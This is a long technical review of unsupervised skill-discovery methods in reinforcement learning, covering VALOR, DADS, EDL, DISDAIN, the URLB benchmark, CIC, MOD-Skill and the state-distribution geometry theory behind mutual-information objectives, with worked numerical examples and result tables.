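*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam et al., 2018) showed that VIC and DIAYN fit one template. A policy turns a skill label into a path through the environment, and a decoder recovers the label from the path. VIC's decoder reads only the end of the path, and DIAYN's reads every state separately. The paper's own method, VALOR, reads the path as a whole, so it can distinguish skills that pass through the same positions in a different order, such as two that walk the same circle in opposite directions.

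VALOR's decoder receives only the changes between 11 evenly spaced snapshots of the agent's path. Two skills that stand still in different poses both produce a row of zeros, so the decoder cannot tell them apart and neither can earn the reward for being distinct. Achiam and colleagues describe this as building in a prior belief that agents should move. This small piece of hand design targets static skills, which were later a problem for the whole family of methods. They also hid the agent's actions from the decoder, because otherwise the decoder could identify a skill from its actions even if those actions had little effect on the environment.

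Achiam and colleagues trained all three methods with 64 skills on a simulated cheetah, swimmer and ant, with broadly similar results. DIAYN learned fastest because it receives reward at every step, but more of its skills went to a fixed state and stayed there. All three methods struggled to learn many skills at once, so the team started with a few and added more, for instance going from 8 to 13, whenever the decoder became about 86% confident. A simulated point robot learned hundreds of skills this way. The team warns that the extra skills may only divide existing behaviours more finely.

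A deeper problem appeared with bodies that were harder to control. A simulated hand learned to point and to bring thumb and forefinger together, but it also learned poses that would be painful for a person. A simulated toddler with 35 controls learned only 40 behaviours in 15,000 rounds of training, all of them extremely unnatural. Achiam and colleagues argue that any purely information-based objective has this limitation, because the movements people regard as natural are a tiny share of what a complex body can do, and the objective does not favour them.

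Their test of whether the skills helped with a later task was also disappointing. They froze a set of VALOR skills from a particularly good run and trained a high-level policy on top to steer the ant through a maze. It only matched a hierarchy trained from scratch and a flat agent. Frozen random skills did much worse, so the discovered skills were usable, but they did not reduce the training needed on this task.

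### DADS: skills that a planner can predict

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, argued that diversity is not sufficient. If a skill takes the ant to a different place each time, a high-level policy cannot build a long route out of it. Their method, DADS, therefore asks for skills whose effects are easy to predict. It maximises the mutual information between the skill and the next state s′, given the current state s:

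I(s′;Z|s) = H(s′|s) − H(s′|s,Z).

The first term is large when the skills between them produce many different next states. The second is small when the next state is predictable once the skill is known. DIAYN trains a network to guess the skill from the state, whereas DADS trains one to predict the next state from the current state and the skill. Sharma and colleagues call this network the *skill dynamics*. The reward is

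r = log [ q(s′|s,z) / average of q(s′|s,zᵢ) over skills zᵢ drawn at random ].

If the network gives the observed step a probability of 0.9 under the skill that is running and 0.1 under the only other skill, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log 1.8 = 0.59, the same as in the DIAYN example. The average approximates a quantity that nobody can compute. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation breaks the guarantee of step 5 above, because the inequality for this term is in the wrong direction. It also assumes that any skill might be running in any state, which is reasonable for walking but might not be for tasks such as handling tools.

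The payoff comes when a task arrives. The agent already has a model of what each skill does, so it can plan without further learning:

1. The planner draws a batch of candidate skill sequences, for example 50.
2. It uses the skill dynamics to simulate where each sequence would take the robot, and scores the result with the new task's reward.
3. It shifts its next batch towards the better candidates and repeats this several times.
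4. The robot runs the first skill of the resulting plan for, say, ten steps, and then the planner starts again.

With this method, the ant walked to goals up to 15 metres away along each axis. On average it got closer to them than a standard planner that modelled individual actions, even when that planner had trained on the test goal. When the ant received reward only at the goal, planning still worked up to about 20 metres, while a flat agent trained to reach goals failed to navigate at all.

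Sharma and colleagues also compared the skills by training the same kind of high-level policy on each set. The policy learned to steer the ant with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills, whose paths varied too much. This does not quite contradict the waypoint result of Eysenbach and colleagues, because their waypoints were under three metres from the start and their policy kept each skill for 100 steps instead of 10.

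Rewarding predictability also made the robots steadier. The half-cheetah rarely flipped, because landings are hard to predict, and a simulated humanoid that normally collapses learned to walk in several directions. The same reward would discourage any useful skill with an uncertain outcome, such as throwing.

### Which coordinates count

The comparison between DADS and DIAYN on the ant depended on human help for both methods. Sharma and colleagues limited what the networks had to guess or predict to the ant's x and y position on the floor, which they call the *x-y prior*. They report that DIAYN needed this prior to learn a competitive set of navigation skills. DADS learned fairly consistent skills without it, and more consistent ones with it.

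Eysenbach and colleagues had introduced this technique themselves, but used it only in one extra run of the waypoint task. They gave the discriminator just a function f(s) of the state, the position of the ant's centre of mass, and the high-level policy did better. They present this as a way to add supervision and note that, unsurprisingly, more supervision gives better results.

The restriction changes which differences between skills earn reward. The ant's full observation has 111 numbers, and skills can be told apart by any of them, including the bend of a knee. Discarding part of the state cannot add information about the skill, so I(Z;f(S)) is never greater than I(Z;S). With x and y alone, skills can earn reward only by going to different places. The designer therefore has to know in advance that later tasks will involve going to places. For a robot that stacks cups, the cup's position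 would be a better choice than the robot's own.

The x-y prior is a design choice similar to HIRO's, which lets the manager set positions but not speeds. An engineer who builds a walking controller that accepts velocity commands also makes such a choice, but the x-y prior prescribes much less, because the agent still has to discover how to walk. DADS can do without the prior on some bodies. Its humanoid learned to walk with a model of the full observation, though Sharma and colleagues withheld the robot's absolute position from the policy so that skills would work anywhere.

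Some designer knowledge is harder to spot. Eysenbach and colleagues keep −log p(z) in the reward partly because it makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator beats chance, which encourages the agent to stay alive. In the standard hopper environment, an episode ends when the robot falls. At a reward of 0.59 per step, a skill that stays upright for 1,000 steps collects 590, and one that falls after 20 steps collects about 12. Some hoppers fell over at once anyway, but others may have learned to balance partly because someone wrote this rule into the simulator. Achiam and colleagues likewise gave their ant a small penalty for falling over.

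### Was the objective wrong, or only the estimate?

By the early 2020s many researchers had concluded that mutual information alone was a poor objective, so they added bonuses to it or replaced it. Andrew Levy and his co-workers instead blame the way earlier methods estimated mutual information.

Suppose two skills both stay in the middle of a room. The discriminator assigns each skill a probability of 50% everywhere, so the reward is zero everywhere. If one skill then visits the left-hand corner, the two become easier to tell apart, but the reward there is still zero because the discriminator has not yet trained on the change. Nothing encourages the skill to return to the corner. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) describes this stall for overlapping skills. The stall is similar to the exploration problem that Gregor and colleagues had reported in VIC.

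As the derivation above shows, the bound is tight only if q matches the true p(z|s). Earlier methods train q to match the current skills, so the bound can be far too low for any other set, and these methods undervalue changes that would make the skills much more diverse. *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025) instead gives q the parameters of the skill policy being evaluated as an extra input. It treats a whole set of skills as one choice, estimates the set's diversity with a q trained for that set, and moves towards sets that score higher.

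They tested the method in small simulated worlds where each skill lasts seven actions. The scores are in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm, so 8.0 nats corresponds to about 2,980 distinct skills.

| Method | Room, agent receives its position | Room, agent receives an image | Crossing corridors, image | Pushing an object, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | 8.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
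| The same, without the extra input to q | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| VIC | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| DIAYN | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

The second row is the most informative because only the bound changes, and the score falls by roughly half. The gaps to VIC and DIAYN are harder to interpret. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative estimates for those methods are too low, and some of the difference may come from the measurement rather than the skills.

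The choice of environments also favours the argument. When an agent observes only its position, skills are distinguishable if they go to different places, so a better estimate of distinguishability must also improve coverage. An ant with 111 observations can have distinguishable skills that go to the same places, and a tighter bound would also reward distinctive knee angles more accurately. Levy and colleagues chose small environments partly so that they could check by eye whether the skills covered them, which they say is difficult for the ant or the humanoid, and partly to save computation. Their method trains a separate estimator for every parameter of the skill policy and also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions.

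## Why many discovered skills barely move, 2020 to 2026

Levy and colleagues tested their skills in small worlds where it was easy to see whether the agent moved around. On simulated robots, discovered skills are often static poses. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained DIAYN on a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot in *CIC*, and all the skills they pictured were frozen in place. They note that another team had already described DIAYN's skills as static "yoga" poses. Eysenbach had earlier used DIAYN to produce half-cheetahs that ran and did backflips.

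Part of the difference came from the simulators. Eysenbach and colleagues used OpenAI Gym, where a fall ends the episode. Laskin's team used the DeepMind Control Suite, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the robot is lying on the floor. Laskin's team trained a one-legged hopper in both simulators with three rewards: DIAYN's, a *curiosity* reward for reaching states that the agent predicts badly, and a constant 1 per step. They measured how much task reward each agent collected. In Gym the constant reward did best, because an agent could only get more of it by staying upright longer. In the Control Suite only curiosity scored much above zero. The test covers one robot, and task reward is only a rough sign of varied behaviour, but the results suggest that ending episodes after a fall was responsible for some of DIAYN's early success.

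### A new place earns nothing

Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, worked out why agents trained on mutual information stay close to home. With N equally likely skills, DIAYN's reward for being in state s while following skill z is

r = log q(z|s) + log N,

where q(z|s) is the discriminator's probability for the correct skill. Suppose there are ten skills. If only skill 3 ever visits a certain corner, the discriminator learns to give skill 3 a probability of 1 there, and the reward is log 1 + log 10 = 2.30. In a room that no skill has entered, the discriminator has no data. If it gives every skill the same probability, 0.1, the reward is log 0.1 + log 10 = 0. An agent that leaves its corner for the new room therefore loses reward, and it loses more when there are more skills. A discriminator that could also answer "none of these skills" would make things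 worse, because the reward in unfamiliar places would then fall towards minus infinity.

DADS has the same problem. In an unfamiliar state, a step is about equally improbable under every skill, so the ratio inside the reward's logarithm is about 1 and the reward is about 0.

The calculation assumes perfect estimates, but real networks also produce estimates for places they have no data on. Campos and colleagues plotted the discriminator of one trained agent and found that it had divided the whole maze into zones, one per skill, including parts the agent had never entered. The agent could therefore earn the full reward in a new room. But it earned just as much as soon as it crossed into the current skill's zone, close to the start, so the reward gave the agent no incentive to go further.

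Campos and colleagues tested simplified versions of DIAYN and DADS, each with ten skills, in a maze ten units on a side with narrow passages between its parts. The agent observed only its own position, could move a little under one unit along each axis per step, and had 50 steps. Both methods mostly divided the starting room among their skills and went no further than an untrained policy that moved at random. They were also far too sensitive to where the agent started. In a corridor 12 units long, they found completely different skills when the start moved from the middle to the left, although the same places were within reach.

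### Four skills, four cells

Better exploration can fix low rewards for new places, but it cannot fix a case that Laskin and his colleagues describe in the CIC paper. An agent on a 10 × 10 grid has four skills, each of which steps to a different neighbouring cell. The skills are equally likely, so H(Z) = log 4 = 1.39. The agent's cell identifies its skill, so H(Z|S) = 0. The mutual information is therefore 1.39, the maximum for four skills, even though the agent has explored only four of the 100 cells.

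Four skills that walked to the four corners of the grid would score no higher than four that barely move, and the agent would have to learn longer routes. Levy and colleagues attribute weak skills to poor estimates of mutual information, but on this grid the skills can be useless even when the estimate is exact.

More skills would help on the grid, where an agent with 100 skills can reach the maximum only by giving each skill its own cell, although Laskin's team point out that this amounts to memorising the map. On a robot, even a very large number of skills can fit into a small space, because any measurable difference is enough. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical four-legged robot that reveals its skill while walking by lifting the end of one leg to either 9 or 10 centimetres at a particular moment. A network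 that predicts the robot's motion accurately could tell the two skills apart, while a person would see one gait. The paper also reports a real case in which several skills all made a robot turn clockwise, even though the reward included mutual information.

They fix this by adding random noise to the input of the network that guesses the skill. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the best possible guess between heights of 9 and 10 centimetres is right only 54% of the time, but a guess between two heights 20 centimetres apart is right 98% of the time. The noise therefore removes almost all the reward for small differences but keeps it for large ones. Whoever sets the noise level decides how large a difference must be to count, and a sensible level for a height will not suit a speed.

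### Exploring first

Campos and colleagues proposed a different repair, which they call EDL after the title of their paper. It separates exploration from skill learning:

1. Collect a set of states spread evenly over the environment, by whatever method works.
2. Train a network to compress every state in the set into one of ten codes and then reconstruct it. Each code comes to stand for one region, and each region becomes a skill.
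3. Train a policy that receives a code and earns more reward the more probable its current state is under that code.

The reward in step 3 is fixed, so it does not depend on where the policy has already been. From the start of training, the policy gets full reward for reaching a distant room if that room's states are in the collected set.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on step 1. In a simple square maze, an existing exploration method that favours rarely visited states was good enough, and EDL's skills spread over the whole maze while the older methods never reached the right-hand side. The same exploration method failed in the maze with narrow passages. Campos and colleagues replaced it with an oracle that supplied valid positions directly, so their picture of skills filling that maze shows what steps 2 and 3 can do after perfect exploration. Step 3 also had trouble because its reward, like HIRO's,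 measures straight-line distance and ignores walls. The policies got stuck in dead ends until the team added a technique for escaping them.

Covering states evenly also requires a choice of coordinates. In these mazes the state is just a position, so the choice is obvious. For a robot, covering joint angles evenly would probably produce skills that hold poses again. But EDL lets a designer state a preference openly. When Campos and colleagues collected states only from the right half of a tree-shaped maze, all ten skills went there.

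### A bonus for disagreement

In *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) kept exploration and skill learning together and added a bonus to the reward. They observed that a discriminator can be uncertain about a state either because several skills go there, which is bad, or because it has had too little training data from there, which more visits would fix. The usual reward penalises both kinds of uncertainty equally.

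Their method, DISDAIN, separates the two by training several discriminators on the same data from different random starting weights. Where data is plentiful they come to agree, and where it is scarce they tend not to. The bonus is

H(average of their predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is uncertainty, as before. Take two skills and two discriminators. If both discriminators answer 50–50, the bonus is zero, since they agree that the skills overlap. If one gives 90% to the first skill and the other gives 90% to the second, their average is 50–50, with an uncertainty of 0.69. Each prediction alone has an uncertainty of 0.33, so the bonus is about 0.37.

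Strouse and colleagues tested the bonus on a four-room grid with 104 cells. The agent started in a corner, each skill lasted 20 steps, and the reward depended only on where the skill ended, so up to 103 skills were possible. Without the bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With it, they learned about three times as many and explored all four rooms. These counts are averages over the better half of 20 runs, and the best runs reached about 90 skills. A simple bonus for rarely visited cells worked equally well on this grid. To check that the extra skills were useful, the team picked each cell in turn as a goal and ran whichever skill the discriminator rated most likely to end there. Agents with more skills reached more goals.

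Counting visits does not work on Atari because almost every screen is new, so the comparison there was between DISDAIN and random network distillation (RND), a widely used curiosity bonus. Over 57 games with 64 skills each, DISDAIN raised the effective number of skills, and a policy that switched between the skills at random scored more points. RND did not help, and larger RND bonuses did harm.

DISDAIN's main assumption is that its discriminators disagree wherever the agent lacks data, which depends on how the networks generalise. On Atari, discriminators with hidden layers never came to agree, so DISDAIN had to use 40 linear ones. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) calls the bonus for disagreement "consumable" because once a few skills have visited a new area, the discriminators agree about it and later skills get no bonus there. Those later skills can stay near the start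 permanently.

### The 2021 benchmark

Earlier teams had each chosen their own environments and ways of scoring skills. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, with three simulated bodies (a walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm) and four tasks for each, such as standing, running or reaching a point. An agent practises for two million steps without task reward, then trains on one task for 100,000 steps with reward. Its score is its performance as a percentage of what an agent reaches after two million steps of ordinary training on that task. The benchmark counts as solved when scores come close to 100%.

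The eight methods compared all used the same underlying learning algorithm and differed only in their intrinsic reward. Three were curiosity methods, including RND. Two, APT and ProtoRL, rewarded the agent for spreading its states widely. The other three, DIAYN, APS and SMM, learned skills.

None of the methods came close to solving the benchmark, and the best scored between 40% and 70%. As a group, the skill methods did worse than the curiosity methods and the methods that spread the agent's visits across many states. Longer practice did not reliably help, since scores stayed flat or fell in nine of 18 comparisons as the practice phase got longer. When agents received joint angles and speeds instead of images, those that skipped the practice phase were competitive with most of the methods.

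The later CIC paper reran all eight methods with these inputs. The table averages its scores over each body's four tasks.

| Practice phase | Walker | Four-legged robot | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 28% | 49% |
| DIAYN (skills) | 45% | 71% | 15% |
| APS (skills and spread) | 51% | 48% | 38% |
| RND (curiosity) | 69% | 67% | 53% |
| APT (spread) | 73% | 78% | 45% |
| CIC (skills and spread) | 82% | 73% | 74% |

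DIAYN's practice phase more than doubled the four-legged robot's score but badly hurt the other two bodies' scores. The standing task benefited most, rising from 392 points to 851 out of 920, which makes sense if the robot had spent its practice holding poses. *Balancing State Exploration and Skill Diversity in Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) argues that robots need static behaviours such as standing as well as dynamic ones such as running, and that mazes, where skills differ mainly in where they end, do not test for this. The poses did not help an arm that had to reach across a table, and an agent with no practice scored three times as high on that task.

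*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores on the benchmark, even from images, but observes that the practice and test environments are almost identical. This weakness favours agents that build a model of the environment, since the model stays accurate when the agent is given a task.

### CIC and larger skill spaces

Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) was the first skill method to lead the benchmark. Laskin and his co-authors thought that earlier methods had too few skills, as on the grid, and that most of them, unlike DADS and APS, did not explicitly reward varied behaviour. DIAYN used a list of at most 128 skills, whereas CIC represents each skill as a vector of 64 numbers between 0 and 1.

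Telling so many skills apart requires a different kind of discriminator. One network maps each skill to a point in a learned space, and another maps each *transition* (a state and the one after it) to a point in the same space. The networks train on batches of 1,024 recorded transitions, learning to place each skill closer to the transition it produced than to the other 1,023. This is *contrastive* learning, and it also gives a lower bound on mutual information.

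The reward for a new transition is roughly the average log distance, in the learned space, to its nearest neighbours among the transitions the agent has already recorded. A frozen robot keeps producing the same transition, so these distances are close to zero and the reward is very low.

CIC scored 0.77, ProtoRL 0.65, APS 0.43 and DIAYN 0.40 on the benchmark's main summary statistic, which ignores the top and bottom quarters of runs. Laskin's team concluded that there is "nothing wrong" with maximising mutual information and that what matters is how well a method approximates it, which is the main takeaway of AIhub's *unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (2022).

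The CIC paper's own experiments only partly support this. The team tested four versions of the reward on the walker and the four-legged robot. Rewarding both variety and how recognisable each skill was scored 0.62. Rewarding variety alone scored 0.78, so the team adopted that version. The final method therefore does not directly reward skills that an observer can tell apart, which was the original idea of DIAYN. The contrastive networks still matter because they shape the space in which the agent measures variety. On the standing task, the policy collapsed when the team removed either the networks or the reward for variety. Explicit exploration probably supplied much of what DIAYN lacked. The large skill space probably helped too, since with fewer than about ten numbers per skill, CIC did no better than DIAYN before adapting to the task.

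The benchmark is also a weak test of whether the agent has a useful set of skills. When a task arrives, CIC spends its first 4,000 steps trying skills in which all 64 numbers are equal, from all 0 to all 1 in increments of 0.1. It keeps the best one and trains the network's weights on the task for the remaining 96,000 steps. In practice, a discovered skill is thus a starting point for ordinary training. Options were meant to be combined by a high-level policy, but no such policy is used here.

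Rewarding variety has drawbacks as well. Laskin and colleagues say that most CIC skills are rather chaotic, although holding one skill fixed can isolate walking or flipping. *Skill Disentanglement in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (Dave and Rueckert) describes a choice between static skills that discourage exploration and skills that cover more but are hard to tell apart. A robot frozen in a pose is unlikely to break anything, but the benchmark's designers warned that robots trained without task reward could harm themselves or their surroundings as they become more capable.

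Later work has continued to combine skills with exploration rewards. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a plain list of skills, or a single cloud of them, is too simple to represent varied behaviour. Their method, DiMS, arranges skills in several clusters, learns the clusters' positions while the policy trains, and includes a curiosity term in the reward. They report that DiMS consistently beats a wide range of earlier methods on URLB, and that the clusters were critical to the gains while the choice of curiosity term made little difference.

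### What the discriminator sees

The poses returned in 2026, when Cui and colleagues gave a single discriminator every motion variable of a simulated Unitree A1. Their method, MOD-Skill, has no exploration bonus. It changes what the discriminators see. The full comparison, with 100 skills in each case, was:

| What the discriminator receives | State coverage |
|---|---|
| Body speed and turning rate | 42.9% |
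| The same, plus tilt | 49.6% |
| The same, plus joint angles and joint speeds | 22.2% |
| Three discriminators: speed and turning; tilt; joints | 58.7% |

The reward for the three discriminators is the average of their log-probabilities for the correct skill, plus log 100. This greatly reduces the reward for standing still. Suppose all 100 skills hold different poses with the body level. The joint discriminator identifies every skill and contributes log 1 = 0. The other two do no better than chance, and each contributes log 0.01 = −4.61. The reward is (0 − 4.61 − 4.61)/3 + 4.61 = 1.54, a third of the maximum. Poses that also tilt the body in recognisable ways can reach two thirds. To reach the maximum, the robot must also move at recognisably different speeds.

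Cui and colleagues got more varied movement from a looser estimate of mutual information, which averages three discriminators that each see only part of the motion. That average can never exceed the information in the whole motion and usually falls well short of it. The result fits poorly with the idea that better skills come from better estimates of mutual information.

To measure coverage, they ran every skill for 20 seconds and recorded nine quantities: speed along three axes, rate of turning about three axes, and the direction of gravity relative to the body, which takes three numbers. They divided the range of each quantity into 50 slots, calculated the share that at least one skill had entered, and averaged the nine shares. The "18.3%" improvement in their abstract is relative to the second row of the table and amounts to 9.1 percentage points.

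This measure leaves out joint angles and joint speeds, which make up 24 of the 33 numbers that the third discriminator in the table received. The standing poses differ mainly in these values, so a robot that had mastered 100 distinct poses would get almost no credit for them. A measure that included the joints might have ranked the four versions differently. Ignoring poses is sensible if the robot only has to cross a room, but less so if it has to crouch under a table or hold a leg against a door. In both cases, the experimenter decided which diversity counts, both in choosing what the discriminators see and in choosing what to measure.

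The match between the two choices does not explain the whole result, because the discriminator in the second row was given exactly the nine quantities that the measure counts, and the three-part version still beat it. But the measure counts each quantity separately, so a skill that runs straight and another that spins on the spot together fill the same slots as one that runs in tight circles. The hand-set penalties also discourage motion that the measure rewards. The heaviest one punishes vertical speed, and a lighter one punishes pitching and rolling.

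MOD-Skill's second component is a policy network built from six smaller networks that the design forces to produce different features. Cui and colleagues support it by showing that its reward rises faster than that of an ordinary network of similar size. They do not report its effect on coverage, and in their other experiment the version whose reward rose fastest was the one that stood still. They also demonstrated the learned skills on a real A1, but did not measure success rates or test whether the skills help with a later task.

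## What theory says a diverse set of skills can prepare for, 2021 to 2026

URLB has only twelve tasks, but a proof can cover every possible task if the environment is simple enough to analyse. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) works out how well skills that maximise mutual information prepare an agent for a task that has not yet been specified. The results also apply to DIAYN, an earlier method that Eysenbach and Levine both worked on.

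### Policies as points, rewards as directions

The proofs assume a finite list of states and a reward that depends only on the state. They describe each policy by where it spends its time:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in state s at step t), summed over all steps t.

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. These shares are the policy's *state distribution*. Multiplying each state's share by its reward and adding up the results gives the return, apart from a constant factor. Two policies with the same state distribution therefore earn the same return on every task, even if their motor commands differ greatly.

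Suppose an agent can choose which of three rooms to be in at every step, including the first. If it always stays in room 1, its distribution over rooms is (1, 0, 0). If it divides its time evenly, its distribution is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The possible distributions, plotted as points, fill a triangle whose corners are the distributions of the three policies that always stay in one room.

In most environments the agent can reach only part of the triangle. A robot that starts in room 1, for example, has to spend some time there. The reachable part never has dents, because an agent that can reach two distributions can also reach any blend of them by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode to decide which policy to follow. Eysenbach and colleagues also show how to build a single policy, with no coin and no memory, that has the same blended distribution. The reachable set is therefore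 a *polytope*, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions.

A reward assigns one number to each state, so it is an arrow in the same space. A policy's return depends on how far its point lies in the arrow's direction. If a ruler held at right angles to the arrow slides across the polygon in that direction, it last touches either a corner or a whole edge, which has a corner at each end. So for every reward, at least one of the best policies sits at a corner. Every corner is also the best point for some reward.

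A complete set of skills would therefore have one skill at every corner. Eysenbach and colleagues call the search for the smallest such set the *vertex discovery problem*.

### Why the learned skills miss most corners

In this picture, mutual information is the average KL divergence from each skill's distribution to the centre, which is the average distribution of all the skills:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(z) · D_KL(ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s)).

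With three freely chosen rooms, the best solution is one skill per room. The centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and each skill's divergence from it is log 3 = 1.10, so the mutual information is 1.10. The agent has a skill at each of the triangle's three corners, so for any reward, one of its skills is the best policy.

Eysenbach and colleagues also show a three-state environment in which maximising mutual information produces only two skills. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, give a case of this kind with numbers. The agent has three actions, and the odds of landing in each state depend only on the action. Always repeating one action gives these three corners:

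| Repeated action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Divergence from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.253 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.253 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.105 |

The agent reaches the maximum mutual information, 0.253, by using A and B equally often and never using C. If it uses C 10% of the time, the centre moves to (0.22, 0.39, 0.39) and the information falls to 0.237. If a later task gives a reward only in state 1, repeating C would earn 0.4 per step on average, while the learned skills A and B would earn 0.2 each.

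Eysenbach and colleagues proved three general results about the learned skills:

- **They all sit at corners.** Any other point is a blend of corners, and at least one of those corners has a larger divergence from the centre. Moving the skill there raises the mutual information. Every learned skill is therefore the best policy for some task.
- **They all have the same divergence from the centre.** If one skill is closer than another, as C is above, the best solution gives it a probability of zero.
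- **There are at most as many distinct skills as states.** The centre has |S| − 1 free coordinates, since its shares must add up to 1, and the common divergence is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so |S| skills fix everything. Another skill could have exactly the same divergence only by coincidence, and the proof assumes that no such coincidence occurs.

The polytope can have far more corners than the agent has skills, up to |A|^|S| for |A| actions and |S| states. With 10 states and 4 actions, the agent learns at most 10 distinct skills, while the polytope has up to 4¹⁰ corners, or about a million. An agent that tries out its skills and keeps the best one will therefore do worse than the optimal policy on many rewards. Raising the number of skills it is set to learn does not help, because the extra ones duplicate those it already has.

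The cap on the number of skills matters little for a real robot, which has infinitely many states because its joint angles vary continuously. The gap between skills and corners is a more serious problem. A high-level policy could narrow it by switching skills partway through an episode, since the count applies to an agent that follows one skill throughout. But switching does not help in the three-action example, because neither learned skill ever takes action C.

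Eysenbach and colleagues tested two fixes. The first was to include actions as well as states in the mutual information. This allows more skills, but in their counterexample the skills still covered only three of six corners. The second was to train a separate skill for each state-action pair to visit that pair as often as possible. In a small example, none of those skills was the best policy for a task that gave equal reward in two of the three states.

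### A good start for the worst task

The paper's main theorem is more favourable. It concerns an agent that treats its skills as a starting point and then adapts. Before any task arrives, the agent picks a skill at random each episode, so its state distribution is the centre, ρ. When a task arrives, it moves to a new distribution ρ*, at a cost of

(best possible return − return of ρ*) + D_KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

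The part in brackets is *regret*, the return the agent misses by not being optimal. The divergence is a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution, and the agent picks the ρ* that minimises the sum of the two. By the theorem, the centre of the mutual-information skills is the starting distribution with the smallest sum on its worst possible task, and that sum equals the maximum mutual information.

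In the three-room example, suppose the task gives a reward of 1 in room 1 and 0 elsewhere. An agent starting from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) minimizes the sum of its regret and the penalty for moving away from that distribution by spending about 58% of its time in room 1. The regret is then 0.42 and the penalty is 0.12, a total of about 0.55. If the reward in room 1 is 5 instead, the total is 1.09. No reward can push the total above 1.10, the mutual information of the three skills. For an agent starting from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the total could be as high as log 4 = 1.39 on a task that rewarded room 2.

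The general argument has three steps:

1. Call the best policy's distribution ρ⁺. The agent can always move all the way to ρ⁺, which leaves no regret, so its cost is never more than D_KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ).
2. An adversary can set the reward to log ρ⁺(s) − log ρ(s), and then no response is cheaper than that. The worst-case cost is therefore the divergence from the start to the furthest reachable distribution.
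3. By a classic result in information theory, the start with the smallest such divergence is the centre of the skills that maximise mutual information.

Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to choosing where to put a facility that must serve even its most distant customer. Maximizing mutual information pushes the skills apart and leaves their average in the middle.

The theorem assumes that the agent adapts by moving straight from one state distribution to another. This is equivalent to one exact step of *natural gradient descent*, which measures step size by how much the distribution changes. A real algorithm can only adjust a network's weights, and it has to collect experience to learn how each adjustment changes the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". They also assume that each skill has its own parameters, whereas in practice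 skills share one network.

The theorem concerns the worst case over every possible reward, including a reward for holding one knee at a particular angle. A robot that has learned a hundred distinctive poses is preparing for such tasks, so the theorem is consistent with the frozen robots that DIAYN produced. It guarantees nothing about the few tasks, such as crossing a room, that a designer is likely to set.

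### Starting from the nearest skill

Yang and colleagues object that most practical methods, such as CIC, pick one learned skill and train it further instead of starting from the average of the skills. For these methods, the relevant worst case is the task whose best policy is furthest from its nearest skill. If the skills are bunched together, the best policies for some tasks will be far from all of them.

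Maximising mutual information can still produce duplicate skills. In one three-state example, the polytope has five corners, four of them equally far from the centre. An agent must learn four skills and use them equally often, as in DIAYN. Mutual information is highest when two skills share one corner and the other two share another, so only two of the four are distinct.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose a second score, LSEPIN. It measures how much the state reveals about whether a given skill is running, and takes the lowest value across the set. They prove that, among sets with the maximum mutual information, a higher LSEPIN tightens a bound on the worst-case cost, provided the state space is large and the tasks are far from the centre.

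The evidence from a simulated ant is thin. The score had a correlation of 0.95 with performance on a navigation task, but across only three agents, one of them untrained. Plain mutual information had a correlation of 0.92 across the same three agents.

They also propose replacing KL divergence with *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, given a distance between each pair of states. If all distinct states are 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance between A and B in the earlier table is 0.6, and C is 0.4 from each. Adding up the distances between three skills, counting each pair in both directions, gives 2.8 with one skill at each corner and 2.4 with two at A and one at B, so this total, unlike mutual information, rewards learning C.

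Even this total can miss corners in some environments. Yang and colleagues' last method, PWSEP, learns skills one at a time and places each new one as far as possible from every blend of the earlier ones. They proved that it finds a new corner in every round until none remain, which solves the vertex discovery problem in theory. But an environment with ten states and four actions could require a million rounds. In a small maze, the last skill moved away from the others but did not enter an unexplored branch.

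The method also needs someone to set the cost of moving between states. Yang and colleagues suggest physical distance for physical environments and acknowledge that the choice may require strong prior knowledge. METRA, which also uses the Wasserstein distance, learns a measure of how far apart states are.

### Policies indexed by reward

Another family of methods trains a policy in advance for every reward within a certain range, rather than collecting corners one by one, and looks up the right policy when a task arrives.

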